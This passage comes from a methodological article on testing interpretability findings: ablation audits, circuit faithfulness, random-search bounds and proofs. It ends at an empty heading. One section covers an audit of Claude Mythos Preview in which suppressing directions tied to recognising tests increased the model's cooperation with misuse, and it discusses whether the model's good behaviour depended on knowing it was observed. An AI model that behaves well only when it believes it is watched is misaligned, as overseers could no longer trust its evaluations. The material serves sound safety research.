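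A general claim, such as "models like this one develop a head that attends to the previous token", may be true of a new model, but a claim about a specific component, such as "zeroing head 5 in layer 3 has this effect", can't be expected to be. Attribution scores are claims about specific components, because each score is attached to a particular component of a particular network. Trott's evidence for the general claim is limited, since the study measured what the heads attend to and not how removing them changes the model's output.

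Part of a finding can survive a small enough change to the model. After a ROME edit, for example, S points only to the edited MLP layer. If an ablation replaces that layer's entire output with a fixed value, the layer's own computation has no effect, so the original and edited models give identical results. All measurements from such ablations therefore remain valid, but measurements from ablations that leave the layer working may not. Ordinary fine-tuning can change weights throughout the network, so no measurements are sure to remain valid unless most of the components were kept fixed.

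### Why not simply run the intervention?

Transportability theory was designed for situations where the decisive experiment is impossible, too expensive or unethical. Neural networks seem different because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and manipulate everything inside them with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. An engineer with access to the weights could ignore the conditions in this section, make the intended edit and see what happens.

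When an engineer already has a particular edit and a set of prompts, running the edited network takes little compute and is more reliable than any prediction. It also answers some questions that Joshi and colleagues consider largely unverifiable, such as what the model would have written in response to the same prompt under an intervention that nobody performed. If the ablation is specified and the network is deterministic, the researcher can perform it now and find out. This is harder when the claim is about a human concept like honesty, because it may be unclear which change to the activations would count as changing the model's honesty and nothing else.

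An engineer has to choose an edit before testing it. At a million tests a second, trying every set of eight filters in ResNet-50 would take more than 10¹⁶ years, so any practical search relies on predictions about untested sets, even if the engineer tests the set it selects. An auditor who wants to show that *no* small set has some effect must also rely on such predictions, and has no final candidate to test.

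Running a targeted edit shows its effect only on the prompts used. An engineer who tests the edit before release doesn't have to extrapolate from a different intervention, but does have to extrapolate the average effect to prompts that users will write later. That prediction can be wrong if the mix of prompts changes.

Trott considers a similar objection, that automated methods could soon analyse every new model from scratch and make generalization unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble one another to make sense of all the results. For editing one model, though, the objection is strong. If the analysis is easy to repeat, repeating it is better than arguing that an old result still applies.

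Full access to the model makes the conditions easier to meet. An engineer can measure effects on individual prompts, add joint ablations where a factor structure looks doubtful, and include likely edits in the fitting distribution from the start. Someone who reads a published finding about a model they can't run has none of these options and depends on the study to report the replacement value, the sizes of the ablated sets and the separate effects for different kinds of prompt.

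## What random ablations can and cannot establish in an audit

An auditor who can't run a model often has to judge other researchers' claims about its circuits. The three common claims are that the behaviour needs the circuit, that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, and that nothing outside the circuit matters. Each of the first two can rest on a single ablation, but the third is a claim about a huge number of ablations.

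### Needed, enough and nothing else

Suppose someone claims that A and D are the zebra network's circuit for recognizing a zebra on grass. Zeroing both lowers the score from 4 to 1 and removes the label, so the network needs the circuit. The result doesn't show that the network needs both A and D, because zeroing D alone would have done the same. Larger circuits pass this test more easily, and the whole network always passes.

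To test whether the circuit is enough to produce the label, the researcher ablates everything else. With B and E at zero, the score is 3 and the label doesn't change. But a circuit of B and D would also pass both tests, so passing them doesn't show that a circuit is the only one.

The third claim, that nothing else matters, can mean two things. In the weaker sense it is true, because zeroing B, E or both never removes the label while A and D work. The stricter sense is *completeness*, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) defines as the circuit and the full network giving similar outputs under any knockout. The circuit fails this test because B matters once A is gone. Zeroing A leaves the full network's score at 4 but lowers the isolated circuit's score from 3 to 0, so something outside the circuit can replace A.

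| Claim | Test | Sets of components to ablate |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour needs the circuit | ablate the circuit | one |
| The circuit is enough | ablate everything else | one |
| Nothing else matters while the circuit works | ablate parts of everything else | every subset of the rest |
| The circuit is complete | ablate the same parts of the circuit and of the full network, and compare | every subset of the circuit |

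Even a circuit of 20 components has about a million subsets, so researchers usually test only some of them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes a check that needs less computation. It ablates the whole circuit and uses a statistical test of whether the remaining network's performance is still related to the intact model's. If it is, relevant information remains outside the circuit. However, the check ablates only one set of components.

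The results of all these tests also depend on the inputs. Researchers usually study a circuit on inputs that produce the behaviour, while an auditor may care more about inputs that normally don't. In the zebra network, for instance, zeroing B alone never changes a label, but copying B's output from a zebra photograph into a run on a horse photograph adds a label.

### A random search that finds nothing

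Suppose an auditor draws 100,000 random sets of eight filters from ResNet-50's 22,720, ablates each set, and never sees the effect of concern. If a share p of all such sets had the effect, the chance of missing it every time would be

(1 − p)^100,000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000, so the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 3 in 100,000 sets of eight have the effect.

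There are about 1.8 × 10³⁰ such sets, though, so the result is compatible with about 5 × 10²⁵ of them (3 in 100,000) being effective.

It does rule out some simple possibilities. If ablating one particular filter always caused the effect, whatever else was missing, about 35 of the random sets would have included that filter. Larger groups are much easier to miss:

| Smallest group that causes the effect | Share of sets of eight that include it | Expected number in 100,000 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance of including it |
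|---|---|---|---|
| 1 filter | 1 in 2,840 | 35 | 8,500 |
| 2 filters | 1 in 9.2 million | 0.01 | 28 million |
| 3 filters | 1 in 35 billion | 0.000003 | 105 billion |
| 8 filters | 1 in 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ | 5 × 10³⁰ |

If the effect required ablating a particular pair of filters, such as two that compensate for each other, the auditor would have a 99% chance of never drawing a set that contains both. But about 2 × 10²³ sets of eight filters contain that pair, and ablating any one of these sets could cause the effect.

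Running more random ablations lowers the bound only in inverse proportion to their number. With a million draws, it would be 3 in a million. If only one set had the effect and the auditor never repeated a draw, the auditor would have to test 95% of all sets to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The bound would limit the probability of harm if eight filters failed by accident, with every set of eight equally likely. It doesn't apply when a person or an optimizer searches for harmful sets, because their choices don't follow the distribution the auditor sampled from.

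The random ablations must also be of the same kind as those the claim covers. Shah and colleagues ablated 1,136 filters at a time to fit their scores, so those 100,000 runs give no bound for sets of eight. Similarly, a bound from zeroing filters on one collection of photographs does not cover other replacement values or other photographs.

### Faithfulness scores

Researchers often use a *faithfulness* score to summarize whether a circuit is enough on its own. They ablate everything outside the circuit and report the percentage of the intact model's margin that remains.

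Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the handmade circuit for the task in which GPT-2 small has to name Mary. The original researchers had reported 87%. Miller and colleagues varied three choices:

- whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them;
- whether to use mean or resampled values;
- whether to ablate at every word position or only where the circuit's description called for it.

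Depending on these choices, scores could exceed 100% or fall below 0%. Ablating connections at specific positions matched the original description of the circuit most closely, but gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. In a made-up example, the full model has margins of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has a margin of 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 2/2.5 = 80%, while averaging the per-prompt percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Miller and colleagues also found substantially higher scores on the real circuit when they averaged percentages.

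The average score can be good even when errors on individual prompts are large. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few other prompts had scores that reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommended reporting the worst case along with the average.

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, for which the right circuit should be clear. In one of them, a connection carried information about word positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit had to include this connection when they ablated by zeroing, which destroyed the information, but not when they ablated by resampling, which replaced it with identical information. They concluded that the best circuit depends on the ablation and the metric as well as the prompts.

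More recent work adds the choice of faithfulness threshold to this list. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one trained to resist adversarial inputs, again on the name task. The two models' circuits were the same size at 85% faithfulness, but the ordinary model needed a much larger circuit near 100%. Yet the ordinary model did better, at 0.87 compared with 0.60, on a summary score that averages over circuits of all sizes. Whether one model has a simpler circuit than another therefore depends on how faithful the circuits have to be.

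Agreement on a single input is even weaker evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a very small circuit can match the model on one input by coincidence while computing something quite different. Adding more of the model's real connections can then worsen that match.

### Shared circuits and interchangeable circuits

A circuit may be necessary for a behaviour only because the model needs it for almost everything. Li and Subramani looked for components that appeared in the circuits for all six of their tasks in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They found 14 whole MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the beginning-of-text token. Disabling such a circuit would damage unrelated abilities as well as the behaviour an auditor cares about.

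The method used to find a circuit also affected which components it contained, sometimes more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits of large components with an average overlap of 0.23. One of those methods, applied to two different tasks, gave an average overlap of 0.56.

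Circuits made of neurons were more specific to their tasks than circuits made of large components, but they were inconsistent from one example to the next. In the median case, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up about 4% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 78% to 89% for large components. An auditor who monitored only the recurring neurons would miss most of those the method identifies as important on a given input.

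Different circuits can also do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found this with a copying task, in which a model reads a sequence of unrelated words, sees the start of the sequence again, and has to predict the word that followed it the first time. The study used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and drew the words from four frequency ranges, plus a mixture. It searched for a circuit three times for each combination of model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

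Several different circuits can each pass tests of necessity and sufficiency. In the largest model Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. Yet when they tested circuits on the data from a repeated search, accuracy stayed within about 2% of its original value. Ablating any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to at most 0.44%, and in the four larger models, every circuit retained at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

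To check that their methods could detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first word of the prompt. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In all six, the connections found for one rule didn't help with the other. An insensitive test is therefore unlikely to explain why the copying circuits performed similarly.

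Whether a circuit seemed sufficient also depended heavily on which connections the test kept. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the search did not select. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points. An auditor who is told that a small set of connections is sufficient should check that the test kept only those connections.

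### Significant under one ablation but not another

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated part of the study on a grammar task, in which models had to choose between "is" and "are". With resample ablation, circuits in Pythia-410M did 1.9 percentage points better on words from their own frequency range than on other words, a statistically significant difference. With zero ablation, the difference was 0.2 points and not significant.

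Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that a significant result under one ablation but not another is not in itself evidence that the two disagree. When they tested the difference between the two ablations directly, it wasn't significant (p = 0.22). Zeroing had also cut the circuits' accuracy to 35%, which left little room to detect an advantage.

The same warning weakens one of the paper's arguments about the copying task, where connections found for one frequency range helped slightly more with that range than with others. The paper attributes this to resampling, partly because the advantage wasn't significant under mean ablation. But in three of the five models, the estimated advantage was larger under mean ablation. In Pythia-1B, for example, it was 6.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 under resampling. The zeroing results fit the paper's explanation better, but those results are also weak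 evidence because zeroing left the larger models close to chance.

A finding that fails to reach significance under a second ablation is neither confirmed nor refuted. The useful figures for an auditor are the estimated difference between the two ablations and the uncertainty of that estimate.

### From a needed head to a known role

Researchers often go further and say what a component does, for example that an attention head selects addition over subtraction. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how much evidence such a claim requires. The study covers three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. It separates four properties:

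1. *Necessity:* ablating the head damages the behaviour.
2. *Decodability:* a simple classifier can read the requested computation from the head's output.
3. *Repair:* restoring the head's original output on the same prompt undoes the damage.
4. *Transfer:* moving the head's output into another prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's computation.

Five heads in the Qwen model looked promising on questions about clock times. Ablating them together reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt reversed 82% of that reduction.

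Quirke then copied this head's output from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. This rise doesn't show that the head transferred addition, because copying from a prompt with the *same* computation as the target produced a larger rise of 1.338. The head had carried over general information from the other prompt, not the operation. In the study's main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads had the first three properties, but none passed the transfer test.

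These failures don't rule out a transferable representation of the operation in the models. The transfer tests covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and only attention heads. Quirke checked whether the general approach could detect a transferable state known to exist. Adding a function vector to an ambiguous prompt raised success from 27% to 80%, but the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do something else. In small transformers trained for the purpose, an override worked in one of three training runs, and the other two hadn't formed a suitable state to transfer. Quirke had no positive control that matched the failed tests on attention heads.

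One part of the study supports a limited negative claim. Quirke tried to switch the inner operation in expressions such as (a + b) × c by adding a direction to Qwen's activations. None of the 32 attempts in either direction produced the other operation's answer. The 95% interval for the success rate ran from 0 to 10.9%, and Quirke had decided beforehand that 30% would count as a substantial effect. The result rules out a substantial effect for this direction at this layer, but not for a different direction or for a change spread over several layers.

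### Searching for the worst inputs

A circuit can also fail on particular inputs even when the researcher ablates the same components. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such inputs for three published circuits. The first performs the name task, the second predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation, and the third completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year.

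For each task, the test paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 inputs that supplied replacement values, making a million pairs. It then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities of the circuit and those of the full model, which is 0 when the two are identical.

| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
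| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The years circuit was the most reliable. Its most likely answer matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases. The name circuit did worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit activate only in romantic contexts. If so, the claim that nothing outside the circuit matters would be true of most test sentences but not these.

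The comparison was stricter than the original ones because the replacement values could come from a sentence with a different object and place. This may be partly why the average divergence was large, but an auditor would still care about the gap between the average and the worst case.

A random sample of inputs can bound how common large errors are, but no finite sample can bound the largest possible error without further assumptions. If an auditor draws 299 inputs independently, the largest error in the sample is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence, because the chance that no error exceeds that percentile is about 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. A formula derived by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso uses a lower-ranked error from a larger sample. For the same percentile and confidence, 1,049 inputs are enough to use roughly the 99.5th percentile of the sample instead of its maximum.

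The million pairs also contain less information than a million independent samples because each input appears in 1,000 of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest counting the pairs as 1,000 samples, which is cautious.

### Proofs about circuits

Hadad and colleagues use proofs instead of sampling. One guarantee, *patching robustness*, covers every reachable replacement value. Another, *input robustness*, uses one fixed replacement value for each component outside the circuit. It ensures that the circuit's output stays close to the full network's on every input in a stated region, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel.

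To prove input robustness, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network, feed both the same input, and have verification software bound the difference between their outputs. They also searched for circuits in the ordinary way, by checking sampled inputs, and then tested whether the results held over the whole region:

| Images | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Average size: sampled | Average size: proved | Time to find a proved circuit |
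|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Road signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second in each case, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits were only slightly larger. Similarly, in the test of patching robustness, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held for every replacement value the region could produce.

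These guarantees extend to *every* subset of components outside the circuit if the inputs used for patching include those used for testing and any mixture of reachable activations is also reachable. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under these further conditions, adding components to a circuit with both guarantees can't break them. Ablating only some of the outside components is the same as adding the others to the circuit, so the output stays within the tolerance whichever of them someone ablates, which is the third claim in its first sense.

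The condition on mixtures is hard to meet. In the zebra network, for example, A and B never disagree on a photograph, so a mixture of two reachable states may be unreachable. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee doesn't cover damage to the circuit itself, inputs outside the region, or values that the network can't produce there, such as −2 for E. Verification is also far too slow for current language models.

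Hadad and colleagues also searched exhaustively for groups of up to three components from which a faithful circuit must include at least one. Unlike a random search, an exhaustive search can show that no such group exists, but it was feasible only because their networks are small.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) instead guarantee that the choice of components doesn't depend on a few examples. They delete each example from the dataset with probability q, run any circuit-finding method on what remains, and repeat this many times. They keep components that the method nearly always selects, reject those it nearly always leaves out, and leave the rest undecided.

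Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r examples. With probability qʳ, the random deletions remove all the changed examples, and the change has no effect. It can therefore shift the share of runs that select a component by at most 1 − qʳ. If q = 0.9 and the method selected a component in more than 95% of runs, five changes could lower that share by at most 41 points, to no less than 54%. Most runs would still select it. (Since the researchers estimate the shares from a finite number of runs, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.)

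Anani and colleagues' certified circuits were up to 80% smaller than ordinary ones and up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar images. But their guarantee is about which components are on the list. They do not prove that the listed components are enough, or that ablating the others is harmless. An auditor who sees the word "certified" needs to know whether the certificate covers datasets, inputs or interventions.

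### The Claude Mythos Preview audit

In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing three directions related to being tested or observed moderately increased the model's cooperation with human misuse but had limited effects on power-seeking.

The increase shows that at least one internal change of this kind made the model behave worse in the audit's scenarios, whatever untested interventions would do. The random control directions make general disruption a less likely explanation. It is reasonable to conclude that some of the model's good behaviour depended on information in the directions being tested, though they may also have carried something else.

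The limited effects on power-seeking support a much narrower conclusion, about those three directions only. Anthropic chose them for their meaning instead of drawing them from a wider population, so the calculation for random sets doesn't apply to them, though it could apply to the controls. If 50 independently drawn control directions had no effect, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of directions from the same source would have an effect. The auditor would still know little about a direction that someone had optimized to increase power-seeking.

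The lack of a large effect is fairly good evidence that the model's restraint in those scenarios didn't depend on recognizing a test, but only if suppression removed its ability to do so. If the model could still recognize tests by other means, it might have behaved well for that reason, and the result would be uninformative. Either way, the result wouldn't show that no internal change could make the model seek power.

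## Testing a finding before relying on it

Anyone who can run the model can test a finding before relying on it. The order of the steps matters because several precautions work only if taken before the measurement.

| Step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the intended intervention, the outcome and the limits | the limits change once the result is known |
| 2. Fit on interventions that resemble the intended one | the attribution model is wrong about the intact network or about small sets |
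| 3. Choose on some inputs and measure on others | the effect shrinks on new inputs |
| 4. Compare predicted and measured effect sizes | their ratio is far from 1 |
| 5. Compare with random interventions of the same size at the same place | the controls do as much as the chosen intervention |
| 6. Vary the replacement value and the strength | the effect disappears under another reasonable value |
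| 7. Measure side effects | other outputs change by more than the limit |
| 8. Refit near the chosen intervention and repeat from step 3 | each new choice also falls short of its prediction |

### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

People can usually find a way to count a result as a success after seeing it. Before running the test, researchers should therefore specify the exact edit, the inputs, the output measure, the smallest useful effect and the largest acceptable side effect. If anyone will rely on the predicted size of the effect, they should also specify how close the prediction must be to the measured effect.

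Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, applies a rule of this kind to a claim about language models' explanations. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, yet the models rarely mentioned it when explaining their answers. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the models still used the cue internally while explaining.

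One test looked for a direction in the activations that encodes which option the cue named. It then edited the activations along that direction and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved, on a scale where 1 is the effect of really changing the cue. Before opening the test data, Eftekharizadeh had fixed three requirements:

- the 95% interval for the effect excludes zero;
- a control direction that carries no information about the cue has less than half the effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval for that ratio;
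- the 95% interval for the control's own effect lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

A model that fails the test might still use the cue, either through another layer or in a form that a single direction can't capture, so a failure means only that the finding is not established. Passing doesn't prove the finding either. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits along the cue direction and the control direction turned out to differ in size. Eftekharizadeh reported this problem along with the pass and did not change the rule.

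A claim that something has *no* effect also needs a limit on how large a difference still counts as none, since a non-significant difference may only mean that the experiment was too small. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* compared real and control ablations in an image classifier and set this limit at 0.10 percentage points of accuracy, after a pilot but before the main runs. Repeated control ablations of the same block typically varied by about half that much. But an absolute limit is easy to meet when all the effects are small, and ablating one block of this classifier lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average. The study therefore also reports the difference as a share of the accuracy lost.

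### Fitting on interventions like the intended one

Shah and colleagues' scores predicted best at the ablation sizes they were fitted on. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) show how badly predictions can fail when interventions differ from those used for fitting. They studied a simulator in which a disease spreads between neighbours on a grid. Such simulators can be slow, so researchers often train a *surrogate*, a faster model that predicts the simulator's output. An attribution model is likewise a surrogate for a network.

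Dyer and colleagues trained each of three kinds of surrogate in two ways. One training set varied the infection rate and other settings but kept them constant during each run. The other also included runs with a lockdown, which set the infection rate to zero for a few time steps. The table divides the error of the surrogate that never saw a lockdown by the error of the one that did:

| Surrogate | Tests that include lockdowns | Tests without lockdowns |
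|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 14.2 | 0.71 |
| Epidemic equations plus neural network | 5.5 | 0.70 |
| Epidemic equations alone | 2.7 | 0.24 |

The surrogates trained without lockdowns were more accurate on tests without lockdowns, so anyone who used such tests to choose surrogates for studying lockdowns would have picked the wrong ones. In one example, a lockdown sharply reduced infections in the simulator, but the surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that infections would temporarily rise.

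As Dyer and colleagues point out in a footnote, both training sets consisted of interventions. They differed only in which interventions they included, so having experimental data was not enough. The last row also shows that training on a mixture can make a model less accurate. The epidemic equations alone had little freedom to fit both kinds of run, and including lockdowns made them about four times worse on runs without lockdowns. A plain sum of scores is similarly rigid, so fitting it to a mixture of small and large ablations may produce a compromise that fits neither well.

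Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, provide evidence from language models. Their method gives every component a score and improves the scores by gradient descent. At each step, it:

1. draws a random number k of components to keep;
2. gives each component a weight between 0 and 1, higher for higher scores, so that the weights add up to k;
3. mixes each component's own output with its output on a different input, in proportion to the weight;
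4. adjusts the scores so that the model holds on to its original answer.

For example, if three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k is 2. Only the size of the set is random. The current scores determine which components the method mostly keeps, so it always trains on the kind of set it would select. The method leads the public ranking on the MIB benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

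Arora and colleagues also varied the direction of the training intervention. The standard version patches the components outside the top k and rewards the model for keeping its original answer. The alternative patches the top k and rewards the model for switching to the other input's answer. Each version did better on tests that intervened in the same direction as its training.

Set size also mattered. Drawing small values of k more often helped the method find better small circuits among MLP neurons in all eight extra tasks tested. On one grammar task, a score that rewards accuracy in small circuits rose from 0.62 to 0.70. But the method scored lower on MIB's own measure, which gives more weight to large circuits.

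Fitting on sets as small as the intended edit can take a lot of compute because each component then appears in very few runs. A practical compromise is to use larger random sets to find a shortlist of components, then fit again on small sets drawn from that shortlist.

### Choosing on some inputs and measuring on others

Suppose an engineer tries 20 edits that all work equally well, and measures each with standard error s. On average, the top-scoring one will look about 1.9s better than it is. Measuring that edit again on fresh inputs removes this bias.

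Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into three sets: one for developing the method, one for making choices such as which layer to use, and one for a single final analysis. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, regardless of what an intervention there would do. Choosing a layer because an intervention worked there, and then reporting that it worked, would have partly guaranteed success. An engineer who only wants a working edit can choose the layer by intervention results, as long as the final measurement uses inputs that weren't used to make the choice.

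Replacement values need the same care, because averaging over the test inputs lets information from the test into the intervention. This may not matter in practice. The MambaVision study computed its averages from 256 of its 50,000 test images, and excluding those 256 from the test changed no effect by more than 0.024 percentage points.

### Comparing effect sizes as well as rankings

Two common scores for attribution methods measure different things, and neither measures whether predictions are the right size. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses both to evaluate estimates of how much each part of a prompt influenced a model's response.

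The *linear datamodeling score* is computed from random removals, here of parts of a prompt instead of training examples. It is the rank correlation, across these removals, between the summed scores of the remaining parts and the measured probability of the original response.

The *top-k drop* tests a targeted ablation. The researcher removes the k parts with the highest scores and measures

log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without those k parts)

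A larger drop means the method found more influential parts. Both results, like the held-out correlation, would stay the same if every attribution score doubled. If a method predicts drops of 1, 2 and 3 and the real drops are 10, 20 and 21, its rank correlation is 1.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) predicted how an image classifier's loss would change after retraining without a random 1% of its training data. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the real losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. They had to rescale the existing methods' predictions to the right spread before plotting them against the real losses, but their own predictions needed no adjustment. These tests used random removals, so they don't show how well the method predicts the effect of removing specifically chosen data.

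In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments, the two scores rank methods at least roughly alike. Their method estimates influence from the model's attention weights, using a coefficient for each head that they learned from random ablations. On both scores, it beat a gradient method and a plain average of the attention weights, and it did about as well as fitting a separate attribution model to each response.

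In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) report similar agreement for training data. For their targeted test, they remove the most influential examples, retrain the network and check whether it now misclassifies a test example it used to get right. Their method outperformed existing ones on this test and on the linear datamodeling score.

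This agreement offers limited reassurance because all the methods compared add up separate scores. They all ignore interactions and differ mainly in how accurately they estimate individual effects, and better estimates should help on both tests. When Heidari and colleagues compared attribution models that treat interactions differently, accuracy on random subsets diverged from accuracy on targeted removals.

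The missing check is simple. For the chosen set C\*, the researcher divides the measured change by the predicted one:

[f(z, C\*) − f(z, ∅)] / [g(C\*) − g(∅)]

Doing this for several sets, such as the top two, four, eight and sixteen components, shows where the prediction starts to fail. A ratio near 1 for random sets but far from 1 for chosen ones suggests interactions or selected errors. A ratio about equally far from 1 for both suggests that the scores are on the wrong scale, which is easy to correct.

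Retraining a network gives a slightly different result each time, so even a perfect attribution method can't predict one retrained network exactly. Ablating a fixed, deterministic network has no such randomness. If the ablation's replacement value is also fixed, any gap between prediction and measurement on a given input is the attribution model's error.

### Random interventions of the same size

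An edit can have a large effect because it disturbs a sensitive part of the network, regardless of what the component there computes. A fair control therefore has to match more than the number of components. The MambaVision study matches the size of the disturbance and where it enters the network.

MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba layers. Mean ablation replaces a block's output x with the average x̄, which adds Δ = x̄ − x to the signal. The control adds the entries of Δ in shuffled order. For example, if Δ is (3, −1, 0), the control might add (−1, 0, 3), which has the same length but is no longer aligned with what the block computed.

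Ablating the block that seemed most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than for any other block. Ten shuffled versions lowered it by 1.29 points on average, and a second kind of control, which flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, lowered it by 1.35. The network is fragile at that point, so the block's high rank is little evidence of what the block computes. The controls can detect a real difference when there is one. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls did.

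A single control can mislead. For one block of a third classifier, Swin-T, the real ablation was 1.65 points worse than the first shuffled control, but only 0.32 points worse than the average over ten shuffles.

When an edit combines several components, the control must also preserve how their disturbances line up. Ablating all six of MambaVision's attention blocks lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffling each block's disturbance differently lowered it by only 4.2 points, but this also destroyed the alignment that makes the disturbances add up in the real ablation. Using one shuffle for all the blocks in each stage of the network increased the control's drop to 7.8 points. The combined effect of the six blocks is therefore far larger than the size and alignment of their disturbances can explain. But for three of the four pairs of blocks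 with the strongest interactions, the aligned control explained nearly all of the extra damage.

When a researcher fits an intervention to data, the control should be fitted the same way. In all three repetitions on Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh's cue direction had a larger effect than a random direction with the typical shape of the model's activations. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the cue direction failed the test.

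Patching needs its own control, because almost any activation copied from another run may disturb the output. When Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it, the output moved by 0.194. Activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which option the cue named.

If many random edits of the same size work as well as the chosen one, the scores contributed little to the choice and deserve little trust the next time. This matters even to an engineer who only needs the edit to work and may not care why it does.

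### Other replacement values and strengths

An effect that appears under zero ablation but not under mean or resampled ablation may come from the misleading signal that zeros introduce (spoofing) rather than from lost information. The replacement value can also change which attribution method works best. Arora and colleagues found that gradient methods that did well when circuits were tested by patching did much worse when circuits were tested by zeroing.

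The averages used in an ablation have to come from the same kind of inputs as the test. When the MambaVision study ran the classifier on larger images, with averages from those images, real ablations lowered accuracy by an average of 0.23 percentage points more than their controls. The difference disappeared when the averages came from the smaller images, because the mismatch added an irrelevant disturbance to both the real and control ablations.

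The size of the disturbance can also depend on the replacement value. Mean ablation moves an activation from its current value to the average, while resampling moves it to another random value. The difference between two independent values has twice the variance of the difference between one value and the average, so the typical disturbance from resampling is √2 times as large. If resampling does more damage than mean ablation, the larger disturbance may be the only reason.

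Varying the strength of an intervention, such as by halving a component's output before zeroing it, shows whether the effect grows steadily or appears suddenly. An effect that appears only at the last setting is harder to predict from other data. The plan should list the strengths in advance, because raising the strength until something happens is another way of searching for a positive result. The outcome should be a continuous quantity, such as a margin. Eftekharizadeh notes that if a model always writes its most likely next word, an intervention can shift all the probabilities and still leave the text unchanged.

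### Side effects

Tracking only one metric can miss an intervention's side effects, because that metric may improve while others get worse. The MambaVision study froze the settings that the six Mamba blocks normally adapt to each image. The classifier's accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points, but the average log-probability of the right class rose. The classifier's average confidence also rose, from 0.61 to 0.73 overall and from 0.40 to 0.48 on images it got wrong.

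Rises and falls can cancel in an average, as they did for Shah and colleagues' ballpoint-pen edit, so reporting the average *absolute* change and the worst cases is safer.

The tests should also include inputs that are unusual but plausible. On clean images, ablating MambaVision's early Mamba blocks did not do significantly more harm than the controls. When the researchers added noise to the images, ablating some of these blocks did up to 4.1 points more harm than the controls, so an edit to these blocks could look harmless on clean images but do damage on noisy ones.

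### Refitting near the chosen edit

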